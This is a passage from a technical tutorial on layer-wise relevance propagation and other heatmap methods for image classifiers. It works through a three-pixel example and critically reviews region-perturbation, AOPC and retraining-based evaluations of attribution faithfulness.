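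LRP-α1β0 ranks the first two pixels the other way round. B's contribution to the output is negative, so B gets no relevance, and only A's division of 2 into 4/3 and 2/3 remains. The first pixel comes out on top because the rule counts its support for A and leaves out its support for B. If B did not exist, the score would be 3 and the map $(2, 1, 0)$, which is the same pattern on a larger scale. Guided backpropagation was blind to B in the same way. For a positive prediction, LRP-α1β0 produces only positive or zero relevance in the hidden layers, so an all-positive map is no sign that the network found nothing against the class. (Deep networks can push these maps further, towards a single pattern that hardly depends on the class, a problem that a later section examines.)

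Raising ε to 1 also moves some relevance to the first pixel. B is less active than A, so ε weakens B's message more, and the messages from A and B to the first pixel no longer cancel. Samek and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and ε = 100 in their 2015 comparison. At ε = 100 in this network, the first two pixels receive almost equal relevance, about 0.00075 and 0.00077. A real network can have much larger sums, so the same ε would usually distort its map less, but it can still change the order of the pixels as well as the strength of the map.

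The third pixel gets 0 under every rule. It is black, with a value of 0, so it contributes nothing to any unit. The gradient gave it 1 and deconvolution ranked it first. This is a reasonable answer if the question is what the score is made of, but it causes trouble with images such as the handwritten "3", where the inkless gap on the left is part of the evidence. If black has the value 0, none of these rules can mark the gap. Montavon and colleagues list a special rule for the pixel layer that uses the lowest and highest possible pixel values, $l$ and $h$, and replaces the contribution $x_i w_{ij}$ with

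$$x_i w_{ij} - l\, w_{ij}^+ - h\, w_{ij}^- .$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel with a weight of −2 now counts as 2, because a white pixel in its place would have lowered the unit's input by 2.

### When LRP-αβ conserves the score

The last row of the table sums to 6, although the score is 2 and α − β = 1. The excess comes from unit A, which has a relevance of 4 and no negative contributions. A passes 2 × 4 = 8 to its positive contributors, but the −4 that should balance it is not distributed because there are no negative contributors to receive it. B has contributions of both signs and passes on exactly its relevance of −2, so the pixels get 8 − 2 = 6.

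Samek and colleagues introduced the separation of positive and negative contributions to achieve exact conservation, but the condition α − β = 1 is not enough to guarantee it. When β is above zero, every unit with relevance to pass on must also have at least one positive and one negative contribution. When β = 0, it must have only a positive contribution, and an active unit without a positive bias always has one, because it could not be active otherwise. LRP-α1β0 therefore gives the right total here, although it too would fail at an output whose contributions were all negative.

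One fix is to set α = 1 and β = 0 at any unit with no negative contributions. A then passes on $(8/3, 4/3, 0)$ and B still passes on $(-4, 2, 0)$, so the map becomes $(-4/3, 10/3, 0)$ and sums to 2. But the first pixel has changed from evidence for the class to evidence against it, only because the software handles an empty group of contributions differently.

A tiny negative contribution would also restore the total. Suppose the third pixel had a brightness of 0.001 and fed A through a weight of −1. A's activation would barely change, but this nearly black pixel would receive the whole −4 because it is A's only negative contributor. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of these methods, notes that common software adds ε to the positive and negative denominators separately. This keeps such a faint pixel from receiving much relevance, but it makes the total wrong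 again.

Units in real networks often have hundreds of inputs, so most units probably receive contributions of both signs, and the three-pixel example exaggerates the failure. The failure can still occur systematically, for example in an average-pooling layer, where all the weights are positive and applying LRP-α2β1 would double all the relevance that passes through.

### LRP-ε and gradient × input

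The LRP-ε map for the three-pixel network was $(0, 2, 0)$. The gradient was $(0, 2, 1)$, and multiplying it by the pixel values $(2, 1, 0)$ gives the same map. LRP-ε and the gradient times the input always agree in a ReLU network without biases as ε approaches 0.

To see why, write $g_j$ for the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation of unit $j$. The claim is that $R_j = a_j g_j$ for every unit. At the output this is true, because the relevance is $f(x)$ and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for all units $j$ in some layer. An active unit without a bias has $a_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}$, so its activation is also the denominator of the LRP rule, and the two cancel:

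$$R_i = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, g_j = a_i g_i .$$

The last step is the same as the gradient's backward rule. Inactive units pass nothing back in either method, because LRP gives them no relevance and the gradient through them is zero. Repeating the step down to the pixels gives $R_i = x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. This also holds with max-pooling if LRP sends all the relevance to the largest activation, just as backpropagation sends all the gradient there.

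Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence among the known reductions of one attribution method to another. Montavon and colleagues reach the same product of input and gradient without LRP. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the image by a positive number scales the score by the same number, so the terms $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ add up exactly to $f(x)$.

When a network has biases, LRP may no longer equal gradient × input, or the relevance assigned to the inputs may no longer sum to the output. For example, an output unit with contributions of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1 has an activation of 4. Gradient × input gives the two inputs 2 and 1. If the LRP denominator includes the bias, the inputs also get 2 and 1, but the remaining 1 is assigned to the bias, so their total falls short of 4. If the denominator leaves the bias out, the inputs get 8/3 and 4/3. These sum to 4 but no longer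 equal gradient × input, and they include relevance from a constant that does not depend on the image. Montavon and colleagues advise forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, which is little help in explaining a network that has already been trained.

The equivalence also means that LRP-ε with a very small ε jumps where the gradient does. When the third pixel passes 0.5, unit C switches on and the map changes from $(0, 2, 0.5)$ to $(-4, 4, 2.5)$, although the score stays at 2.5. C has almost no relevance just after it switches on, but the contributions to it nearly cancel, so LRP-ε splits this small relevance into large shares of opposite sign. Samek and colleagues' argument that LRP, like deconvolution, avoids the discontinuous on-off condition in the gradient and so captures more global features is therefore wrong for this version of LRP. A larger ε removes the jump because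 C's messages then start at zero and grow gradually. LRP-α1β0 also removes it.

These results affect how to read a comparison between LRP-ε and gradient saliency. Samek, Montavon and colleagues argued in 2016 that a feature should count as relevant only if the classifier reacts to it and it is present in the image. That is a good reason to multiply by the input, but it applies equally to gradient × input, which needs no relevance propagation. When LRP-ε beats the norm of the gradient in a test, the cause may be the multiplication by the pixel values, the signs that the norm discards, or the biases and the ε that distinguish LRP-ε from gradient × input. Only a comparison that includes gradient × input can separate these causes. The 2015 comparison tested LRP against gradient norms and deconvolution, but not against gradient × input.

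The objection applies most directly to the version with ε = 0.01. It does not apply to LRP-αβ, which differs from gradient × input even without biases, as the maps $(4/3, 2/3, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$ show.

### Gradients and LRP-αβ in one framework

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) says that an earlier unification of gradient-based methods, by Ancona and colleagues in 2018, left out LRP-αβ. The 2026 paper covers both the gradient and LRP-αβ by describing the backward pass as a game between two players, who trace random paths from the output down to the pixels. A path ends early if it reaches an inactive unit. At an active unit it continues to one of that unit's inputs, and the turn passes to the other player whenever the path crosses a negative weight. A pixel's score is the total path weight that arrives on the first player's turn minus the total that arrives on the second player's. This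 difference equals the gradient when the sizes of the network's weights govern the paths (the paper's first theorem). Multiplied by $f(x)$, it equals the LRP-αβ map when the contributions govern the paths and the positive and negative branches carry the factors α and β (the second theorem).

This can be checked on the three-pixel network, where two paths lead to the first pixel, one through A with no negative weights and one through B with one negative weight. The gradient gives both paths weight 1, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. LRP-α2β1 gives them weights 8/3 and 2, so the score is $(8/3 - 2) \times 2 = 4/3$, as in the table. The framework shows that the two methods follow the same connections but weight the paths differently. It does not determine which weighting is better, and according to the paper, other games could describe the same networks. The second theorem holds for ReLU networks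 with the same treatment of empty groups of contributions that produced the sum of 6, so it does not restore conservation either.

### Different rules at different depths

The LRP maps of 2015 mostly used one rule throughout the network, but researchers later found that no single rule suits every layer. According to *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2023), applying LRP-0 everywhere usually gives a noisy map, so people keep it for the upper layers and use LRP-ε in the middle ones. LRP-α1β0 gives smoother maps but discards the evidence against the class. LRP-α2β1 keeps that evidence, but each layer can triple the total absolute relevance, because a unit with a relevance of 1 sends out 2 and −1. Montavon and colleagues report that LRP-α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet but that LRP-α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet, possibly because of this growth.

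A composite uses different rules at different depths. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, describes the version that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended as best practice in 2020. It applies LRP-0 in the fully connected layers at the top and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers below, to combine the strengths of the two rules. The upper layers bring together evidence for and against a class, so a rule that keeps the true balance of signs is most useful there. Fully connected units also have so many inputs that LRP tends to spread relevance across too many of them, which is why Montavon and colleagues suggest using few such layers. Further down, relevance passes through many more units whose inputs cancel, and a rule that limits those inputs' shares keeps noise from building up.

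On the three-pixel network, a composite of LRP-0 at the output and LRP-α1β0 below assigns A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of −1. It distributes A's relevance over the pixels as $(2, 1, 0)$ and assigns all of B's to the first pixel, the only one that excited B. The resulting map is $(1, 1, 0)$, which sums to 2. Unlike the pure LRP-α1β0 map, it includes B's negative contribution to the output, but it still assigns the second pixel no relevance for inhibiting B.

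Composites differ from study to study.

- *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used LRP-ε with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers.
- *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) combined LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ for different types of layer.
- The geoscience study also tested an extra "flat" rule at the lowest layer, which divides each unit's relevance equally among all its inputs. Black pixels can then receive relevance, but the map loses any detail finer than the first filter.
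- *EVO-LRP* (2025) uses the word differently. Its composite is a sum of several finished maps, each from LRP settings that an evolutionary search tuned for a different quality.

Some researchers still use a single rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes using LRP-α1β0 in every hidden layer as an alternative default for images, with the advantage of having no parameter to set.

"LRP" therefore refers to a family of heatmaps, and a result for one may not hold for another. Having a choice of rules also complicates comparisons with the gradient, which has no propagation rule to tune. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that Kohlbrenner and colleagues compared composites with a localisation test, which measures the share of relevance inside the box around the object. Montavon and colleagues suggest choosing the rules by region perturbation, which they call pixel flipping. If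 a study chose its LRP rules with one of these tests and then used the same test on the same images to compare LRP with the gradient, LRP would have an unfair advantage. Samek and colleagues avoided this in 2015 by taking their settings from Bach and colleagues without optimising them.

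## The region-perturbation test and the comparison of 2015 to 2017

If a heatmap marks the pixels a network relies on, destroying those pixels should lower the class score quickly. Region perturbation measures how quickly the score falls. Samek and colleagues used the test to compare gradient saliency, deconvolution and LRP on more than 15,000 photographs, in a 2015 preprint and a longer 2017 journal version.

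### From flipped pixels to destroyed regions

The test began as pixel flipping in the paper that introduced LRP. Bach and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from −1 (white) to 1 (black), so multiplying a pixel's value by −1 flipped it. The prediction for the true class fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, and much more slowly when they began with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first tended to turn a "3" into an "8". They also computed heatmaps of a "3" for the wrong class "8" and flipped the most negative pixels first. Partway through, the network classified the altered digits as "8", so the negative scores had marked evidence against that class.

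Bach and colleagues tested only LRP in this way, and they acknowledged that digits gave it a mild advantage. Networks learn digits well, and people and networks probably recognise them by similar features.

Photographs have no natural equivalent of a flip. A grey box hides a flower, as Bach and colleagues remarked, but not a grey road. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced the flip with random noise and the single pixel with a square region. Their procedure has five steps:

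1. Compute the heatmap of the intact image for the class that the network predicts.
2. Rank the regions of the image by their heatmap scores, highest first.
3. Fill the top region with random values and record the class score of the damaged image.
4. Fill the next region as well, record the score again, and continue for $L$ steps.
5. Average the fall in the class score over the steps and over all the images.

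The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle .$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image with the first $k$ regions destroyed, and the angle brackets denote the average over images. The term for $k = 0$ is always zero. On a plot of the class score against the number of destroyed regions, the AOPC is the average gap between the starting score and the curve, so a steep early fall gives a large value. Some papers instead report the area under the same curve, for which a smaller value is better.

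The ranking comes from the intact image and stays fixed, even though the network may depend on different pixels once some regions have gone.

### The test on the three-pixel network

The network from the previous two sections has the input $(2, 1, 0)$ and a class score of 2. Each pixel is one region, and removing it means setting it to 0. Removing the first pixel raises the score to 3, because unit B switches off and unit C switches on. Removing the second pixel lowers the score to 0. The third pixel is already 0, so removing it changes nothing. With the first two pixels both removed, the score is 0.

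The table ranks the gradient and deconvolution maps by absolute value and the LRP maps by their signed scores.

| Heatmap | Pixel scores | Order of removal | Class score after 0, 1, 2, 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2, 1) | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| LRP-ε, ε near 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 2, then 1 and 3 tied | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| LRP-α2β1 | (4/3, 14/3, 0) | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
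| Deconvolution | (−1, 3, 5) | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| LRP-α1β0 | (4/3, 2/3, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Average over all six orders | | | | 0.83 |

The falls for the gradient are 0, 2, 2 and 2, which average 1.5, the highest average any order can reach on this image. Deconvolution puts the black pixel first, so its first step produces no fall. Guided backpropagation gives all three pixels a score of 1, so it doesn't rank them, and breaking the ties at random would give it 0.83 on average.

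LRP-α1β0 does worse than a random order. It ranks the first pixel highest because it ignores that pixel's support for unit B, and blacking out the pixel raises the score instead of lowering it.

The three maps that share first place look quite different, but they tie because the AOPC depends only on the order of the pixels, not on the sizes of their scores. The LRP-α2β1 map sums to 6 although the class score is 2, and this doesn't lower its AOPC. LRP-ε gives the first pixel 0, although removing that pixel alone changes the class score by 1. This doesn't lower its AOPC either, because the test removes the second pixel before the first, and the class score is then 0 whether or not the first pixel is present.

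The AOPC also carries the units of the class score. Multiplying the network's output weights by 10 would multiply every AOPC in the table by 10 without changing any ranking. Values for two heatmaps of one network are comparable, but values for two different networks may not be. (They also depend on what replaces the destroyed pixels, a choice that the next section examines.)

### How Samek and colleagues set up the comparison

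Samek and colleagues used two pretrained networks without modifying them. Both had the architecture of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition and has five convolutional layers, three of them followed by max-pooling, and three fully connected layers. One was the Caffe reference model, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The creators of MIT Places, a collection of scene photographs, had trained the other on about 2.4 million images in 205 categories.

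They tested the ImageNet network on 5,040 images from ILSVRC2012. They tested the Places network on 5,040 images from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another scene data set. The SUN397 images came only from categories that also occur in MIT Places.

Each region measured 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. They destroyed 100 regions per image, or 15.7% of it, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness of the noise. Two such configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation, so they stopped at 100 steps and 5,040 images. They also destroyed regions in random order for comparison.

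The noise came from a uniform distribution, in which every pixel value is equally likely. Samek and colleagues wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they were concerned that a more realistic filling would bring in the assumptions of the model that produced it. They also wanted to see how the classifier behaves on images unlike its training data. In the same year, Montavon and colleagues, all three of whom had also worked on this comparison, instead recommended keeping the altered image as close as possible to real images, so that the network stays reliable throughout the test.

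The heatmaps came from gradient saliency and deconvolution, each with two ways of combining the colour channels, and from three versions of LRP (α2β1, ε = 0.01 and ε = 100).

### LRP first, deconvolution second

LRP had the largest AOPC on all three data sets. Deconvolution came second and clearly beat the random order. Samek and colleagues published the AOPC values only as curves, so the order of the methods is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. Within LRP, the ε rule did slightly better than α2β1, and ε = 100 did much better than ε = 0.01. Switching on dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units, did not change the ranking of the three methods.

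They attributed LRP's lead over deconvolution to its treatment of negative evidence and its normalisation of the scores, which make the maps less noisy. This explanation fits how the two methods work, but the experiment did not separate the effects of these properties from those of the many other differences between the methods.

The strangest result came from gradient saliency on SUN397, where removing regions in the order it gave lowered the class score less than removing them at random. On MIT Places, with the same network, it was clearly better than random, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues suggested that the SUN397 images lie outside the range of the training data, where training has not properly shaped the slope of the network's function. LRP and deconvolution would suffer less because they do not describe local changes. The suggestion is reasonable, since the two data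 sets shared a network and a set of labels, but nobody measured how far the SUN397 images were from the training images or whether the gradient got worse with distance.

They gave another reason for the gradient's low score, which applies to all three data sets. Following the gradient lowers a class score efficiently only if the pixels change in the exact direction it gives, whereas the test's noise changes them in any direction and by large amounts. Researchers had already shown that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a whole image can flip its label. A gradient that is excellent for finding such changes may still be a poor guide to which square of the image to destroy. The low AOPC is therefore evidence that gradient norms rank regions poorly for removal, but not that they describe the network's local behaviour wrongly.

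The AOPC values were highest on ILSVRC2012, and the methods also outperformed the random order by more there. Samek and colleagues attributed this to the images. An ImageNet photograph often shows one object against a background that matters little, while a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere, so a random order also perturbs it. This probably explains part of the difference, but ILSVRC2012 was also the only data set with its own network, whose scores may be on a different scale.

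The same problem affects a smaller experiment in the paper. As a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the AOPC rose along with accuracy. Samek and colleagues took this as a sign that heatmap quality could be used to judge a network without labelled images. But class scores usually grow during training, and larger scores can fall further, so the AOPC could rise even if the ranking of the regions did not improve.

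### Region size and the 11-pixel filters

An appendix to the journal version repeats the comparison with regions of 1 by 1, 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 19 by 19 pixels. To save computing time, Samek and colleagues left out the random order and measured the other methods against gradient saliency. They also dropped ε = 0.01, which had done poorly, and added ε = 1.

LRP-ε remained the best method at every size, and ε = 1 worked better than both larger and smaller values. Some stabilisation helps, but too much suppresses small contributions that matter. The three-pixel network is too small to show this effect. The second pixel ranks first and the AOPC is 1.5 with ε near 0, at 1 and at 100.

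Second place depended on region size. Deconvolution beat gradient saliency with regions of 9 by 9 and 19 by 19 pixels, but not with smaller ones. Its advantage in the main experiment therefore does not extend to single pixels, where the results favor gradient saliency.

Samek and colleagues attributed this to the size of the networks' filters, which span 11 pixels. Deconvolution maps contain many patterns that look like the filters themselves. A region at least about as large as a filter captures the score of the whole pattern, and destroying it removes that filter's response. Destroying a single pixel hardly affects the response, so the class score barely changes. They argued that LRP did well at all sizes because its high scores often trace the object's outline, and damaging the outline quickly makes the object unrecognisable.

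If this account is right, deconvolution should overtake the gradient at a smaller region size in a network with 3 by 3 filters, but they did not test this. Region size also changes how much of the image the test reaches. One hundred single pixels make up about 0.2% of the image, while one hundred regions of 19 by 19 pixels make up about 70%. A comparison with a fixed number of steps therefore mostly tests the very highest scores in the first case and nearly the whole ranking in the second.

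The authors said they used 9 by 9 regions in the main experiment because 100 steps would then cover a substantial part of the image and because that size roughly matched the filters. By their explanation, matching the filters favoured deconvolution, not LRP, which also performed best at the other sizes.

### Is a heatmap that compresses well a better heatmap?

Samek and colleagues also measured the complexity of the heatmaps. They argued that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant parts of the image, so it should be sparse and orderly, and should compress into a small file. The preprint gives the average file sizes in kilobytes.

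| Format and data set | Gradient saliency | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG, SUN397 | 183 | 166 | 154 |
| PNG, ILSVRC2012 | 177 | 164 | 154 |
| PNG, MIT Places | 183 | 167 | 155 |
| JPEG, SUN397 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| JPEG, ILSVRC2012 | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| JPEG, MIT Places | 25 | 20 | 14 |

The order is the same in every row and matches the order by AOPC. The LRP file was the smallest for almost every image, and LRP also did best on a standard measure of image entropy (how unpredictable the pixel values are). The journal version keeps the plots but leaves out the table.

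These numbers confirm that LRP maps look less noisy, but they are weak evidence that the maps are correct. A heatmap that gives every pixel the same score compresses to a tiny file but doesn't rank the pixels. A heatmap that marks the same central spot in every image would also compress well, whatever the network was doing. And if a network relies on grass texture scattered across a meadow, the correct heatmap is complicated and would compress less well.

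In the table, gradient saliency heatmaps averaged 183 KB on both SUN397 and MIT Places, although the method was worse than random on SUN397 and, at least at first, better than random on MIT Places. File size therefore did not reflect a difference that appeared in the perturbation test. Samek and colleagues called complexity an auxiliary criterion, and it is safest to treat it as a description of how a heatmap looks.

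### Whether the test favours LRP

All five researchers who ran the comparison had co-written the original LRP paper. As precautions, they used other people's networks and kept the earlier paper's LRP settings instead of searching for better ones. But they also designed the test, and an earlier form of it had appeared in the LRP paper as evidence for LRP.

Samek and colleagues answered this concern by arguing that region perturbation does not artificially favor LRP. The test assumes that a good heatmap ranks pixels by their relevance to the classification, which is different from the conservation principle behind LRP. They added that the setup, if anything, put LRP at a slight disadvantage, because a score of zero has no special meaning in these networks.

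The three-pixel example supports the first part of this argument. LRP-α2β1 has the highest AOPC even though it violates conservation, and LRP-α1β0 has the lowest even though it satisfies conservation. AOPC does not depend on the sum of the scores, so it cannot reward a method for getting that sum right.

The region-perturbation test does not depend on conservation, but it still suits LRP's purpose better than the gradient's. It measures how the score changes when the content of a region is destroyed. This is close to what LRP estimates, which is how much the region contributed to the score, and further from the gradient, which measures the effect of small changes. Samek and colleagues themselves said that sensitivity analysis "targets a slightly different problem".

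A more practical difficulty is that the norms over the colour values removed the signs from the gradient and deconvolution maps, while the LRP maps kept theirs. This matters once pixels combine into regions. Suppose a region's score is the sum of its pixel scores, and take two regions of 81 pixels each. The first contains noise, with 41 pixels scoring 1 and 40 scoring −1, and every pixel in the second scores 0.5. With signs, the first region sums to 1 and the second to 40.5, but without signs the first sums to 81 and ranks above the second.

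| | Noisy region | Steady region | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with signs | 1 | 40.5 | Steady |
| Sum of magnitudes | 81 | 40.5 | Noisy |

When heatmap values keep their signs, noise cancels out and the region with steady values ranks first, but without signs the noise adds up. This cancellation could help LRP but not deconvolution or gradient saliency. The comparison included neither unsigned LRP nor a signed gradient, so how much of LRP's lead came from cancellation is unknown.

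### The missing methods and the later tests

Guided backpropagation, although Springenberg and colleagues had published it the year before, did not take part in the comparison either. Nor did gradient × input, which keeps its signs and which LRP-ε equals in a ReLU network without biases when ε is near zero. One detail suggests that multiplying by the pixel values was not the whole reason for LRP's success. The version closest to gradient × input, with ε = 0.01, did much worse than the heavily stabilised version with ε = 100. That evidence is only indirect, but three later tests did include gradient × input or a map equivalent to it:

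- Montavon and colleagues ran pixel flipping on a digit classifier, blacking out patches of 4 by 4 pixels. In the case they show, an LRP map based on deep Taylor decomposition, which uses α1β0 in the hidden layers, made the score fall faster than sensitivity analysis and faster than simple Taylor decomposition, their name for the product of gradient and input.
- *Learning how to explain neural networks* reports a test on VGG-16, a deeper network, in which 100 patches of 9 by 9 pixels took on their own average colour and the probability after the softmax served as the score. The map equivalent to gradient × input did only slightly better than one built on the assumption behind deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Both beat a random order. PatternAttribution, the new method that the paper proposes, won by a wide margin.
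- *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies an adapted AOPC to a transformer, a different type of network, that classifies brain recordings. Over 596 recordings and ten steps, LRP averaged 0.804, more than 15 times the value for a random order. A single LRP map averaged over many recordings and used for all of them reached 0.393, about as much as gradient × input computed separately for each recording.

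LRP clearly beats gradient × input in the brain-recording study, but the network there is not convolutional, and the authors call their evaluation limited in scope. In both the 2015 comparison and the VGG-16 test, the researchers presenting the results had developed the best-performing method.

The choice of LRP rule can greatly affect the result of this test. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, replaced pixels with random colours in 5,000 images each from ImageNet and MIT Places and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. The rule with ε = 1 came first on both data sets and LRP-α1β0 came last. LRP-α1β0 trailed LRP-α2β1 by 49 to 51 points, while LRP-α2β1 trailed ε = 1 by at most 43. The comparison of 2015 did not include LRP-α1β0, so LRP's first place there does not extend to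 that rule. The weakness of LRP-α1β0 is consistent with the three-pixel network, where ignoring the evidence against the class ranked the wrong pixel highest.

The middle of the ranking is less certain. Binder and colleagues changed how LRP passes through normalisation layers, which damp a unit when its neighbours are strongly active, and this alone swapped the places of ε = 0.01 and ε = 100. They state that ε = 0.01 beat LRP-α2β1 on both data sets, but one set of their figures for MIT Places shows the reverse, with LRP-α2β1 about 15 points behind ε = 1 and ε = 0.01 about 20 points behind ε = 1. They describe LRP-α2β1 and LRP-α1β0 as generally giving smooth heatmaps, but both rules did relatively badly. Smoothness evidently does not always go with a good ranking, which is another reason not to rely on file size.

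These results also seem to conflict with the digit test by Montavon and colleagues, in which a map built on α1β0 outperformed gradient × input. Here, α1β0 did much worse than ε = 0.01, which is close to gradient × input. The studies used different networks, images and methods of destroying pixels, and any of these differences could have reversed the order.

The LRP group later changed its procedure. The 2020 review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* fills the removed pixels by inpainting, which extends the surrounding colours into the gap and avoids the visible artefacts of noise. It compares three explanation methods on VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50. All three did much better than a random order and differed only slightly from each other. LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50.

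### Other ways to score the same heatmaps

The AOPC is one of several measures of faithfulness, which can rank the same two heatmaps differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe such measures by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. The AOPC compares the original image with versions in which the top-ranked regions are destroyed, treats a large fall in the model's score as a good response, and averages the results.

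They contrast several measures, including infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in score that a heatmap predicts and the change that actually occurs. A simple version for the three-pixel network blacks out one pixel at a time. The class score rises by 1 when the first pixel is blacked out, falls by 2 for the second, and stays the same for the third.

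| Heatmap | Pixel scores | AOPC (higher is better) | Mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε, ε near 0 | (0, 2, 0) | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| LRP-α2β1 | (4/3, 14/3, 0) | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| LRP-α1β0 | (4/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.75 | 2.4 |

LRP-α2β1 does better than LRP-α1β0 on AOPC but worse on squared error. The rankings differ because of the sizes of the scores. The LRP-α2β1 map gives the right pixel the highest score, but its scores sum to three times the class score. Dividing the map by 3 would cut its squared error from 4.2 to 0.8 and leave its AOPC at 1.5.

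Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such measures must depend on what the explanation is meant to show and how people will use it. Someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph to cover up needs a good ranking, which the AOPC tests. Reading the LRP scores as amounts, for instance to add up the relevance inside and outside a box around the object, also requires their sizes to be right, which a high AOPC does not guarantee.

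## How the replacement value and retraining change perturbation rankings

Region perturbation must replace the pixels it removes, because the network requires a value at every position. Samek and colleagues used random noise, which covered about a sixth of each photograph by the last step of their test. The networks had not trained on images like that. The AOPC includes any fall in the class score, whether it happens because the noise destroyed evidence for the class or because the network responds erratically to images unlike those it learned from.

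In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues at Google Brain (2018) showed how much retraining can matter. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

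*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* acknowledges that this mismatch can make comparisons between heatmaps misleading. Samek and colleagues attributed the gradient's poor result on SUN397 to unfamiliar images, and the same reasoning applies to every image their test perturbed.

Some heatmaps may even benefit from this problem. In the pixel-flipping test of *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, made the score fall fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. Developers of LRP wrote the review, and they connect this result with adversarial examples, which fool a network without removing much of the evidence. They say LRP does not run into such examples.

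*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) ran pixel flipping with two fills, zeros and random noise. The methods tested included gradient saliency, deconvolution, guided backpropagation and excitation backprop, which is the same rule as LRP-α1β0. It is one of the few tests to cover all four methods in some form, but it was meant to illustrate the flaw, not to rank the methods. The paper attributes the fall in the score to both the loss of information in the removed pixels and the unnatural look of an image with isolated pixels missing.

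### Two fills on the three-pixel network

The fill can also change a ranking by changing which pixels matter. In the previous section, we replaced pixels in the three-pixel network's input, $(2, 1, 0)$, with 0. Another common fill is the image's average, which here is 1.

Replacing the second pixel with 1 doesn't change the image, so the pixel that mattered most under the black fill now has no effect. Replacing the third pixel raises the score from 2 to 5 because unit C switches on. Replacing the first pixel leaves the score at 2 because units A and B each fall by 1 and their effects on the score cancel.

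| Heatmap | Order of removal | AOPC, fill 0 | Class score after 0, 1, 2, 3 removals, fill 1 | AOPC, fill 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, 3, 1 | 1.5 | 2, 2, 5, 7 | −2.0 |
| LRP-ε, ε near 0 | 2, then 1 and 3 tied | 1.5 | 2, 2, 3.5, 7 (average of both orders) | −1.63 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1.5 | 2, 2, 2, 7 | −1.25 |
| Deconvolution | 3, 2, 1 | 1.0 | 2, 5, 5, 7 | −2.75 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 2, 2, 2, 7 | −1.25 |
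| Average over all six orders | | 0.83 | | −2.17 |

Every AOPC is negative under the second fill, because no perturbation order lowers the score. LRP-α1β0 moves from last place, below a random order, to a tie for first. The gradient drops from a tie for first to barely above random, and deconvolution drops below random. Neither fill is wrong, since a black fill measures how the network responds when pixels go dark and an average fill measures how it responds when they lose their contrast.

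Measures that use the sizes of the scores also depend on the fill. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces many random sets of $n$ pixels and computes the correlation, across sets, between the sum of the heatmap's scores and the fall in the output. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that here, too, the output may change only because the model never saw such data in training. On the three-pixel network with $n = 1$, the correlation under the black fill is 0.94 for LRP-ε and −0.33 for LRP-α1β0. Under the average fill the order reverses, with 0.50 for LRP-ε and 0.87 for LRP-α1β0.

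In a ReLU network, LRP-ε and gradient × input produce identical maps except for differences caused by the biases, the size of ε or the way LRP treats pooling. Sensitivity-n can therefore distinguish the two methods only by those differences.

### Retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed to remove the mismatch between training and test images. Their procedure, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

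1. Compute a heatmap for every training image and every test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

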